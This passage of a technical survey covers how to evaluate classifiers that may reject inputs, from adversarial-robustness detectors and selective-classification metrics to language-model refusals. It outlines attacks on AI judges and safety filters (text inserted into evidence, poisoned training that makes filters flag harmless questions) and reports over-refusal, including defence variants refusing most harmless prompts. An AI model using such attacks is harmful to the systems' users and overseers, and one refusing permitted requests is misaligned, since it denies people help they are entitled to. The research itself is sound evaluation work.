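Chen and colleagues measured something similar in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its training method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches a network to become less confident the more a picture differs from the original. The network was trained against changes of up to 0.3, and they attacked it with changes of up to 0.4.

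The network did well on the usual measures. It rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%, while networks with ordinary adversarial training and a confidence threshold scored 0% at this budget. But for 99.30% of the test digits, it rejected at least one version of the digit in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.02, which is a twentieth of the budget and about five steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

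The network accepts most digits after smaller changes. If only changes of up to 0.004 (about one step) count, attackers could cause a rejection or an accepted wrong label for 25.2% of digits, barely more than the 24.5% that fail when rejecting altered digits isn't counted as a failure. The accepted region around most digits therefore ends between one and five steps from the original.

### A penalty that depends on the size of the change

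Chen and colleagues propose a rejection loss ℓ(r), which is the penalty for rejecting an input at distance r from the clean one. It lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. They reason that a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered picture, whereas rejection may be the best available response to a heavily altered one. They study two forms:

- The step loss is 1 if r ≤ α₀ε and 0 beyond that, where α₀ is a fraction between 0 and 1 chosen by the evaluator.
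- The ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 1 it falls in a straight line, from 1 for a clean input to 0 at the edge of the budget. A larger t makes it fall faster at the start.

The attacker can now do damage either by getting a wrong label accepted, which costs 1, or by causing a rejection, which costs ℓ(r). The total robust loss assumes that he chooses the worse of the two for each clean input:

> L(f) = E [ max max( 1{ f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} }, 1{ f(x̂) = ⊥ } × ℓ(d(x, x̂)) ) ], where the outer maximum is over every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

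An always-rejecting detector has a total robust loss of 1 under either form, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged and ℓ(0) = 1. The signature detector does little better. If pixel values change in whole steps and the budget is eight steps, the smallest change is one step, and the linear ramp assigns a loss of 7/8 to rejecting it. The detector's total robust loss is then about 0.88, compared with a robust risk with detection of 0.005.

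*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) also studies classifiers under attack that incur a penalty for abstaining, which is small compared with the penalty for a mistake.

### The robustness curve

Different users would choose different rejection losses, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve from which anyone can compute the loss they care about. Let α run from 0 to 1, and let s(α) be the share of clean inputs for which the attacker can either

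- cause a rejection with a change of at most αε, or
- get a wrong label accepted with a change of at most ε.

The robustness curve plots 1 − s(α). At α = 0, only rejections of the clean input count as failures, so s(0) is Tramèr's robust risk with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts as a failure, so s(1) is the standard robust risk.

The curve s(α) is flat for a classifier that never rejects. In the example of one network at four thresholds, accept-all has s(α) = 0.60 at every α, and reject-all has s(α) = 1. The moderate setting starts at 0.37 and the strict setting at 0.48, but both must reach at least 0.60 by α = 1. Raising the threshold only replaces labels with rejections, so when all rejections count as errors, every image on which accept-all fails also fails at the higher thresholds. Whether the moderate setting is better than accept-all overall depends on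 how early its s(α) rises as α increases.

The total robust loss follows from the curve by an integral. Take a clean input for which the attacker can't get a wrong label accepted, but can cause a rejection with a change of aε or more. Its loss is ℓ(aε). Since ℓ falls to 0 at the edge of the budget, ℓ(aε) is also the total amount by which ℓ falls between a and 1, which is exactly the range of α in which the curve counts this input as a failure. Averaging over all inputs gives

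> L(f) = − ∫ s(α) dℓ(αε), with α running from 0 to 1.

The formula has a minus sign because ℓ decreases, and it requires ℓ(0) = 1 and ℓ(ε) = 0. It reduces to s(α₀), a single point on the curve, for the step loss, and to the area under s(α) for the linear ramp.

The published figures for the MNIST network are enough to find a lower limit on that area. With ε = 0.4, a change of 0.02 corresponds to α = 0.05. Between α = 0 and 0.05, s(α) is at least 0.245, because the robust accuracy with detection is 75.50%. From 0.05 to 1 it is at least 0.993. The total loss is therefore at least

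> 0.05 × 0.245 + 0.95 × 0.993 ≈ 0.956.

Chen and colleagues measured 0.977, so if the penalty for rejecting follows a linear ramp, a network that fails on a quarter of the digits by Tramèr's measure is almost as bad as one that always rejects.

### What a reject option can gain

Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues shows when rejection can help despite this penalty. Take any classifier f* with two labels that never rejects, and choose a number δ between 0 and 1. Build a detector that rejects every input within δε of the boundary between the labels and otherwise copies f*. This is the strip design of Laidlaw and Feizi. The theorem says that, for every α,

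> s(α) ≤ R(f*) at budget ε′, where ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

The two terms correspond to the attacker's two options. Suppose the budget is eight steps and the strip extends two steps on each side of the boundary, so δ = 1/4. As before, to get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must move the picture past the far edge of the strip, so it has to start within six steps of the boundary. To cause a rejection, he only has to move it to the near edge. He can do this in at most 8α steps if the picture starts within 8α + 2 steps of the boundary.

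The table shows how far from the boundary a correctly labelled picture can be and still count as a failure.

| Width of strip on each side | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strip (never rejects) | 8 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| 2 steps | 6 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
| 4 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 12 steps |

The bottom row at α = 0 is the case in Tramèr's Theorem 5. Its detector protects the most pictures when rejecting altered inputs never counts as an error, but loses its advantage by α = 1/2. The narrower strip protects fewer pictures at α = 0 but keeps its advantage until α = 3/4. If every clean picture is more than six steps from the boundary, the narrower strip has no failures up to α = 1/2, while the original classifier fails on every picture within eight steps of it.

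Chen and colleagues also prove that the limit is tight, meaning that for any α there are data and a classifier f* for which no detector can do better. The trade-off between small and large α is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. Rejection is still the better choice when the penalty falls with distance, because the strip's additional failures are rejections of large changes, which are penalised less.

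### A practical version: CPR

Chen and colleagues turned this into a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which can be added to any trained classifier. For each input, CPR runs a short attack that tries to change the classifier's label within a small "consistency radius". If the label changes, CPR rejects the input. Laidlaw and Feizi's practical detector worked in much the same way, but with much wider strips. CPR's radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness steps, chosen to reject about 5% of the clean pictures that the classifier labels correctly. The main drawback is the extra computation, since the check takes 10 attack steps for every CIFAR-10 picture and 20 for every MNIST digit.

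They compared CPR with five other detectors on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test pictures from each dataset to measure robustness. They tested each detector with two kinds of attack. An "inner" attack searched for a altered picture within αε of the original that the detector rejected, for example by making the network as unsure as possible. An "outer" attack searched anywhere within the budget for an altered picture that the detector accepted and mislabelled. They designed attacks for each detector, ran them from several starting points with several step sizes, and counted a picture as a failure if any attack succeeded.

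On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, CPR avoided the fault in the confidence-calibrated network. These are the shares of digits that fail when rejections count up to a given size of change:

| Rejections count up to | Confidence-calibrated network | CPR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean digits only) | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.004 | 25.2% | 9.6% |
| 0.02 | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| 0.08 | 100% | 9.9% |
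| Total loss with a linear ramp | 0.977 | 0.340 |

The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are more modest. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1%, compared with 50.0% for the best other detector. Its total loss with a linear ramp was 0.457, compared with 0.507. The networks were small, and the best classifiers that never reject now reach about 74% at this budget.

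CPR also shows the trade-off that the theorem predicts. On CIFAR-10, the same TRADES network without rejection had a robust accuracy of 48.7%. CPR raised this to 57.1% at α = 0, but at α = 1 its accuracy was at most 45.9%.

On MNIST, at the training budget of 0.3, the TRADES network correctly labelled 89.3% of digits under attack without rejection. Adding CPR raised this to 95.8% if rejections of altered digits didn't count as errors, but lowered it to at most 0.4% if every rejection did. CPR's radius here is 0.1, so an attacker who may change pixels by 0.3 can cause a rejection for any digit within 0.4 of the boundary, and the TRADES network has no robustness at a budget of 0.4. With a linear ramp, a simple confidence threshold on the same network had a total loss of 0.095, compared with 0.292 for CPR. CPR is therefore not necessarily an improvement for applications that can't tolerate rejections.

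### The case for free rejection

A system can reasonably refuse to classify an input that somebody has tampered with. An attacker who wants a speed limit sign to be classified as something else fails if the system rejects the sign, and a clerk who checks documents may want the system to reject a re-saved copy.

There is also a logical argument for leaving some rejections unpenalised. If every rejection within the perturbation budget counts as a full failure, a reject option can never help, because replacing ⊥ with any label would do at least as well. This rule amounts to requiring a robust classifier, and researchers build detectors because robust classifiers are so hard to build.

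*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) gives an example of rejection working as intended. It tests JEV as a judge of whether requests are harmful. JEV is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and reports its confidence. It flagged 79 requests before any attack. The strongest attack made JEV's verdicts more lenient on 19 of them, and 7 of those changed to "pass". JEV's confidence was low in all 7 cases, so sending uncertain verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught every one.

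That rule is not always enough. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) attacked seven models of this kind by adding text to the evidence, and found that a confidence threshold did not reliably stop the attack. In one case, two versions of JEV labelled a real credential in code as a placeholder, with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80.

### Harmless changes

Re-saving a photograph or taking it in poor light changes its pixels, as an attack does, and a detector has no access to the cause. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, object that existing methods reject weakly altered images that a classifier could have labelled. Their alternative tries to correct small errors before rejecting an image. Several networks each output one bit for whether the image's label belongs to a particular group, and the bits form a string.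 If the string differs from a label's codeword in only a few places, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it rejects the image. They conclude that this can greatly reduce rejections compared with confidence-calibrated training, if the user can accept some additional mistakes.

Text filters have a similar problem. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) finds that inserting a single word common in attacks into a harmless request raises refusal rates by 40–50%, while comparable neutral words do not.

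A rejection loss based on distance only partly addresses this. Fog can change most pixels in a photograph by far more than eight steps without hiding the subject, and a loss that falls to zero at ε does not penalise a detector for rejecting the foggy image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection loss may also need to depend on the input. Evaluators who care about ordinary noise should test it directly, by re-saving or blurring clean pictures and counting rejections.

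### Forced rejection as an attack

An attacker may also *want* the system to reject. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, point out that a rejected input usually goes to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, which costs more than the model. If a is the share of inputs rejected, the average cost per input is

> cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback.

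They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an input. If the costs are in the same ratio, a system that rejects 1.82% of inputs and sends them to a person costs about 19 times as much per input as the network alone. An attacker could raise the rejection rate to 99.3% with tiny changes to the MNIST digits, and the system would then cost about 994 times as much as the network. In practice, the reviewers would run out of time long before that. Lorenz and colleagues describe an app store whose staff can't keep up with manual malware checks, so legitimate updates stop appearing.

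They demonstrated the attack on systems that reject an input unless a program can prove that no small change would alter its label. They added a white square to a corner of some MNIST digits, gave them random labels, and mixed them into the training data at a rate of 1%. The program could still prove robustness to changes of 0.02 for 97.2% of clean digits, compared with 97.3% without the attack. For digits with the white square, the attack reduced the figure from 97.2% to 33.8%. An evaluation on clean digits would not have revealed the attack. Neither Tramèr's measure nor the total robust loss would have penalised these rejections, since turning black pixels white is far outside the budget.

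An attack can create more work for reviewers even when the attacker has a different goal. The attack that changed 7 of JEV's verdicts to "pass" would also have given a human reviewer 7 more requests to check. Deliberately flooding reviewers may be harder against some systems. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested whether an attacker could fill the review queue with harmless requests, and found that this was possible but did not work against JEV.

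False alarms can also weaken a defence against the attacks it was built to stop. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes attackers who corrupt the training of a safety filter so that it flags harmless questions, perhaps only those about molecular biology or a competitor's products. The operator may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more real attacks through.

Sometimes the model's owner forces the rejections. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them while still predicting the correct label, then uses that uncertainty as a reason to send them through a slow review. An experiment on credit data targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy was 91.71% before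 this training and 91.78% after. Tramèr's requirement would count each of these rejections as an error, because the applicants are clean inputs. But the group made up only 2.16% of the data, so rejecting all of them would add at most about two percentage points to the overall risk.

The manipulated model is right about these applicants much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor detect the manipulation by measuring this gap, using a cryptographic proof that confirms the lender ran its real model but doesn't reveal how the model works. This works only if the auditor's data include enough people from the targeted group.

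## Selective classification: error rates when a system may abstain

Rejection can distort error rates even without an attacker. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may reject ordinary inputs to avoid making mistakes. Here too, a classifier could avoid every error by rejecting every input, but researchers have closed this loophole without requiring a correct label on every clean input.

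Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, wants classifiers to be at least 95% accurate on the inputs they accept, both for each label they predict and for each true label. As Schmaltz points out, a classifier that rejects everything passes this test, because it has no accepted inputs to get wrong. Schmaltz therefore prefers, among classifiers that pass, the one that rejects the fewest inputs. An always-rejecting system then ranks below any other system that passes, but still above one that labels every input with 94% accuracy.

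### Coverage and selective risk

To define coverage (the share of inputs accepted) and selective risk (the error rate among them) exactly, Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, write h for the classifier and g for a selection function, which equals 1 if the system accepts an input and 0 if it rejects it. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, their definitions become

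> coverage = E[ g(x) ], and selective risk = E[ 1{ h(x) ≠ y } × g(x) ] / E[ g(x) ].

These are the values for the network with four thresholds:

| Setting | Coverage | Accepted mistakes | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 1 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Moderate | 0.92 | 20 of 920 | 2.2% |
| Strict | 0.605 | 5 of 605 | 0.8% |
| Reject-all | 0 | 0 of 0 | undefined |

Selective risk alone would favour the strict setting, so readers also need to know the coverage. The risk–coverage curve, which Pugnana and Ruggieri credit to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

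A system can reach near-zero coverage by accident. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, simulated the use of Android malware classifiers from July 2022 to December 2024. At the start of each month, they set each classifier's threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. Malware and ordinary apps both change over time, so a threshold based on old data can reject a very different share of new apps. One version of the CADE classifier accepted fewer than 20 apps in 31 of 150 monthly tests, although roughly 1,700 or more apps arrived each month.

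Herzog and colleagues leave those months out of the average score on accepted apps, so the problem is visible in the share of apps rejected, which they also report, but not in that score.

### Fixing the coverage, the risk or a price

One remedy is to compare systems at the same coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. To get the 80% figure, the evaluator accepts the 80% of test inputs with the best scores, however low those scores are. The system can't improve its result by rejecting more inputs, because the evaluator sets the coverage.

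An evaluator can also set a maximum selective risk and measure coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. An algorithm chooses a threshold to meet a target error rate, and higher coverage at the same target means the confidence score is more useful. A system that rejects everything meets any target, but its coverage is zero, which is the worst possible result.

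If the error limit is 3%, the best of the four settings in our example is moderate, with a coverage of 0.92. If the limit is 1%, the best is strict, with a coverage of 0.605. If the limit is 0.5%, only reject-all meets it. That result can be useful. Schmaltz's method sometimes finds no group of inputs whose estimated accuracy is high enough, and Schmaltz treats this as a sign that the model is too weak or the data insufficient.

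The oldest remedy puts a price on rejection. Pugnana and Ruggieri credit it to Chow's 1970 paper, and some tests of chatbots price an "I don't know" in the same way. If an accepted mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the average cost per input is

> (share of inputs accepted and mislabelled) + c × (share of inputs rejected).

| Setting | Average cost | Cheapest when c is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 0.050 | above 0.375 |
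| Moderate | 0.020 + 0.080c | between 0.048 and 0.375 |
| Strict | 0.005 + 0.395c | between 0.008 and 0.048 |
| Reject-all | c | below 0.008 |

The boundaries in the table are error rates. The moderate setting accepts 315 more images than the strict one, and the network mislabels 15 of them, or 4.8%. Accepting them is worthwhile if the penalty for a rejection, c, is more than 0.048. Likewise, the lowest boundary equals the selective risk of the strict setting, so rejecting everything is best only when c is less than the error rate among the network's most confident answers. If the exact probability p that an answer is right were known, the system should answer whenever 1 − p is less than c.

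We can now see why this field doesn't simply adopt Tramèr's requirement. If the attacker's budget is zero, robust risk with detection is just clean risk, which is Chow's cost with c = 1. A rejection is then as bad as a mistake, so the system might as well guess, and accept-all is the best setting. Tramèr's detectors gain only from rejecting altered inputs, and here there are none, so a reject option is useful only if c is below 1. (Laidlaw and Feizi's weighted sum also reduces to a version of Chow's cost when the budget is zero, with c = 1/(1 + λ).)

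The three remedies are closely related. Pugnana and Ruggieri cite a 2019 proof by Franc and Průša that setting a penalty for abstaining is equivalent to setting a limit on risk or coverage. In the example, a penalty of 0.02, a risk limit of 1% and a minimum coverage of 60% all select the strict setting, though the minimum coverage does so only because the strict setting has the lowest selective risk of those that qualify. Each remedy requires someone to choose a number, and the right number differs between a cancer clinic and a photo album.

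### Averaging over every threshold

Researchers who develop general methods don't know what abstention penalty or limit their users will choose, so they often summarise the curve in one number. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all coverages. Selective risk is undefined at a coverage of zero, but *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) explains that this doesn't affect AURC, because a single point has no area.

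Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) propose a different average in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They start from generalized risk, the number of accepted mistakes divided by the number of *all* inputs, including rejected ones. Its values for the four settings are 0.05, 0.02, 0.005 and 0. At any single threshold, generalized risk has the familiar fault that reject-all gets a perfect score. Generalized risk is the same as attack error with a budget of zero.

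Traub and colleagues average generalized risk over all coverages to get AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. This removes the fault because the system no longer controls the threshold. The evaluator sorts the inputs by confidence and accepts the top one, then the top two, and so on up to all of them. If a network rejects everything by giving every input a confidence of zero, all its inputs are tied. For AURC, *ShiftGuard* and Herzog and colleagues average over the possible orders of tied inputs. If ties are handled the same way in AUGRC, the network scores no better than it would with random confidence scores.

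If we join the four points in our example with straight lines, the area has three parts, each equal to a range of coverage multiplied by the average generalized risk in that range:

> 0.605 × 0.0025 + 0.315 × 0.0125 + 0.08 × 0.035 ≈ 0.008.

Traub and colleagues also derive AUGRC from two properties of the network. Let a be its accuracy without rejection, and let q be the probability that it is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

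> AUGRC = (1 − q) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)².

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is half the probability that, given two inputs drawn at random, the network mislabels both or mislabels only the one it is more confident about. We write q for the probability that the network is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Our network has an accuracy of 0.95, so its AUGRC would be 0.025 if its confidence scores were uninformative (q = ½) and 0.00125 if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one (q = 1). Its actual AUGRC is 0.008, so q is about 0.85.

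All four settings share this AUGRC because they use the same network. AUGRC is useful for choosing a network, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is so high that the network rejects everything. An evaluation of a finished system therefore also needs results at its actual threshold. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) uses AUGRC as its main measure but also reports results at a threshold fixed in advance: the share of patients with each diagnosis that the system keeps, the number of errors among them, and the number of malignant cases it still classifies as benign.

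### How much a confident mistake should count

AURC and AUGRC can disagree about which of two systems is better, because AURC gives far more weight to confident mistakes. A mistake on the most confident input makes selective risk 100% when the system accepts one input, 50% when it accepts two, and so on. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is an average of the system's errors in which each has the weight

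> −ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of inputs about which the system is no more confident. The weights average 1. With 1,000 test images, the version of this formula for finite samples gives a mistake a weight of about 7.5 on the most confident image, 0.69 on the middle one and 0.001 on the last. Under AUGRC, the weight falls in a straight line, so a mistake on the most confident image counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

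Suppose two systems each label 20 inputs. System A makes two mistakes, on its most confident and least confident answers. System B makes three, on its ninth, tenth and eleventh most confident answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Pairs in which the right answer has more confidence than the wrong one | 50% | 47% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.182 | 0.116 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.079 |

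A is more accurate and ranks its answers slightly better, yet AURC favours B. Traub and colleagues regard this as a flaw. They set out five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

- It should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.
- An improvement in either of these, with the other unchanged, should always improve the score.
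- The part that measures ranking should depend on how many swaps would put the answers in the ideal order.
- It should work with any confidence score, including one that doesn't come from the classifier itself.
- It should work with any measure of error, since right or wrong is too crude for some tasks.

In their assessment, AUGRC is the only measure that meets all five requirements, while AURC fails on consistent improvement and on swaps. They drew up the requirements along with the measure, which makes this result less decisive. Two years earlier, three of these researchers had recommended AURC as the primary measure in Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, praising its "meaningful weighting" of accuracy and ranking.

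Traub and colleagues also tested whether the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice. They compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the six datasets. However, in their full results on the original test sets, the same method ranked first or tied for first under both measures on all six.

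On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked DeepGamblers, which trains the network to output a measure of its uncertainty, below a method that runs the network many times with random parts switched off. DeepGamblers was more accurate and better at ranking its answers by confidence. It made 446 mistakes, but just four very confident ones produced large peaks in its selective risk at low coverage. The images behind the confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled in the dataset, so AURC was partly penalising the network for labelling errors. Under AUGRC, DeepGamblers moves from eighth place to third, and the other method drops from fifth to seventh.

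Herzog and colleagues considered AUGRC for their malware study but rejected it because they care most about confident mistakes. If a classifier confidently labels a malicious app as harmless, no analyst will look at it. They instead use E-AURC, which is AURC minus the AURC of an ideal ordering of the same answers. The two measures ranked their methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the choice of measure mattered less for malware than Traub and colleagues found for images.

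In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object that AURC gives extremely large weights to confident examples, although the relative order of those examples usually means little. They propose a training method that ignores differences in confidence above a certain level.

The disagreement is about how much coverage a user needs. In the example with 20 inputs, B makes no mistakes if the user accepts eight answers or fewer, while A makes one. If the user accepts ten or more, A makes fewer mistakes. AURC is a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the test labels and will act on only a small, very confident group of answers. For most other comparisons AUGRC seems better, because a few bad labels can't dominate it. When some coverages don't matter, Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range, which would settle many of these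 cases.

Neither area reflects how serious a particular mistake is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one makes much more serious mistakes, and that the same holds for any measure that depends only on the order of right and wrong answers. Two breast-ultrasound systems could have identical scores if one missed cancers wherever the other raised false alarms. AUGRC can reflect severity if the evaluator replaces right-or-wrong errors with a severity value for each mistake, but then someone has to choose those values. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes other summary measures, several of them meant to fix faults in earlier ones.

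### Coverage on clean inputs and on attacked inputs

Under attack, coverage can mean the share of clean inputs that a system accepts or the share of attacked inputs that it accepts, and a system can have any combination of the two. The signature detector described earlier accepts every signed photograph and rejects every altered one, so its coverage is 1 on clean inputs and 0 on attacked inputs. An always-rejecting detector has a coverage of 0 on both. The two detectors have the same coverage on attacked inputs, although only the signature detector is useful. In selective classification, the counterpart of Tramèr's requirement is therefore a minimum coverage and a low error rate on clean inputs.

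High coverage on attacked inputs can be good or bad, depending on whether the labels are right. Sournac and colleagues want their networks to keep selective risk low on attacked pictures while accepting at least a minimum share of them. This minimum makes sense for a system that has to keep working during an attack, but it rules out a detector that handles attacks by rejecting the attacked inputs, which Tramèr's definition allows.

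AUGRC on attacked inputs has a related limitation, because it ranks those inputs only against each other. Suppose an attack makes two networks mislabel every picture, and the first network gives every altered picture a confidence of 0.1 while the second gives every one 0.99. Both networks have an AUGRC of 0.5, the worst possible value. In use, however, a threshold fixed on clean data might reject every altered picture for the first network and accept every one for the second.

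### Robust networks as selective classifiers

The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues tests whether adversarially robust networks can also detect their own errors. It compares six existing methods of adversarial training with the researchers' own, EV-AT. Within each comparison, all networks have the same architecture, computing budget and attack budget. The researchers trained each network three times from different random starts, then tested it on clean images, attacked images, and images with 15 kinds of ordinary damage such as noise, blur and fog.

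The table gives their results for a large network on CIFAR-10, trained with the simplest of four ways of varying the training pictures. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set, with a budget of 8/255. AUGRC is multiplied by 100, so it runs from 0 to 50. The last column gives the q that Traub and colleagues' formula implies for attacked pictures.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Clean AUGRC | Accuracy under attack | AUGRC under attack | q under attack |
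|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 2.79 | 51.6% | 12.32 | 0.98 |
| The same with AWP | 85.3% | 2.96 | 53.6% | 11.64 | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 3.83 | 52.9% | 12.82 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 3.58 | 55.9% | 11.26 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 3.48 | 56.2% | 11.27 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 3.67 | 50.4% | 14.03 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 2.20 | 55.4% | 10.70 | 0.97 |

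(AWP stands for adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as the pictures during training.)

Higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee better selective behaviour. TRADES labels more attacked pictures correctly than ordinary adversarial training does, 52.9% against 51.6%, but it has a worse AUGRC because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC under attack, although IKL-AT labels slightly more attacked pictures correctly. Across all four ways of varying the training pictures, IKL-AT's mean accuracy on clean and attacked pictures is higher than that of ordinary adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%), but its mean AUGRC is worse (8.00 against 7.85).

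The two properties are still related. In the table, IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have the lowest (best) AUGRC under attack of the six existing methods, although Sournac and colleagues describe them as comparatively weak on this measure. These two methods are also the most accurate under attack, while the least accurate, TRADES-EMFF, has the highest AUGRC.

Herzog and colleagues found a similar mismatch without a deliberate attack on the classifiers. At every labelling budget they used, the malware classifier with the best F1 score did not have the best E-AURC. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For most of the classifiers, rejecting uncertain apps lowered the F1 score on the rest, because it removed correct detections faster than mistakes.

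To limit the effect of attacks on confidence, EV-AT trains a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each label, with a penalty if an attack can change these amounts by a large factor. If an attack can't move an input's uncertainty across the threshold, it can't change whether the system accepts or rejects that input.

The results under AutoAttack may be too favourable to all seven methods. PGD-100, an attack that takes 100 steps in directions that raise the network's error, causes fewer wrong labels than AutoAttack. IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked pictures was about four points higher under PGD-100. But PGD-100 does more damage to selective behaviour, probably because it keeps raising the error after the label has changed and so produces more confident mistakes. With another way of varying the training pictures, IKL-AT's AUGRC rose from 12.14 under AutoAttack to 14.06 under PGD-100,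 and the other existing methods also did worse. EV-AT's lead over TRADES with AWP shrank from 0.75 to 0.27, although all the methods also used the same confidence score in the second comparison.

Even under AutoAttack, these networks must reject most attacked pictures to keep their error rate low on the ones they accept. For networks trained with a fourth way of varying the training pictures, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked pictures each could accept at a selective risk of 5%. It was 26% for TRADES with AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF. An operator might do worse, because finding the threshold that gives exactly 5% requires knowing which attacked pictures the network has mislabelled.

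## Language models that refuse or decline to answer

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. Attackers look for phrasings, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Researchers usually judge a defence by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so researchers also need to measure how often the model answers harmless requests.

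### What carries over from image classifiers

Image evaluations limit an attacker's changes to a distance ε, but requests to a language model have no comparable measure of distance. Changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, and a dangerous question can stay just as dangerous after a complete rewrite. Tramèr's conversion of detectors into classifiers doesn't apply here because it has to search all the inputs within a fixed distance.

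The word "clean" also needs a new meaning. A model should refuse a harmful request, such as one for help with a weapon, even if the user types it plainly, so the counterpart of a clean input is a harmless request. Robust risk with detection checks each clean picture together with its altered versions, but harmless and harmful requests are different prompts, so an evaluator gets two separate rates and has to report both or combine them.

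A harmless request rarely has a single correct answer, so a definition of robustness for language models has to require useful answers instead of correct labels. Counting refusals isn't enough to test for this, because a model that replied "That is an interesting topic" to everything would never refuse but would help nobody, like the classifier that labels every picture "truck".

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle biology questions, counts a generic reply as a refusal. A reply passes if it contains the substance the user asked for, even with warnings attached or parts missing. The graders don't check accuracy, so a confident wrong answer also passes. Other researchers grade quality directly, on a scale or by asking a judge to compare the defended model's answers with those of the undefended one.

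### Defences that look good only on harmful requests

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter to measure refusals of harmless prompts as well as blocked attacks. Its defence monitors how widely a model spreads its attention as it writes, and adjusts the model's internal updates when the spread rises above what is normal for that prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it stopped 97.0% of attacks and refused 1.4% of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts.

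Dang and colleagues then removed parts of the defence one at a time. Without the comparison to the prompt's own baseline, it stopped 93.7% of attacks but refused 77.8% of the harmless prompts. Without the part that accumulates the signal over time, it stopped 94.0% of attacks and refused 83.4% of the harmless prompts. The best of the seven rival defences they tested on this model stopped 91.9% of attacks, so both reduced versions would have ranked above all seven if only attacks were counted.

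The overall score is the share of attacks stopped minus the refusal rate on harmless prompts. This is equivalent to the weighted sum of errors with λ = 1, except that higher is better. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that answers everything. The crippled versions score 15.9 and 10.6, below the 32.5 of the model with no defence.

Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) use a similar score in *AlcaTRAz* to avoid rewarding a defence for disabling the model. They tested 33 open models against 22 types of attack and on 1,120 harmless questions from Quora. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (refusal or irrelevant reply) to 10 (full answer). Their composite score adds the fall in the judge's score on harmful requests to the change in its score on harmless ones. The table applies the composite to their published averages and adds a hypothetical model that refuses everything.

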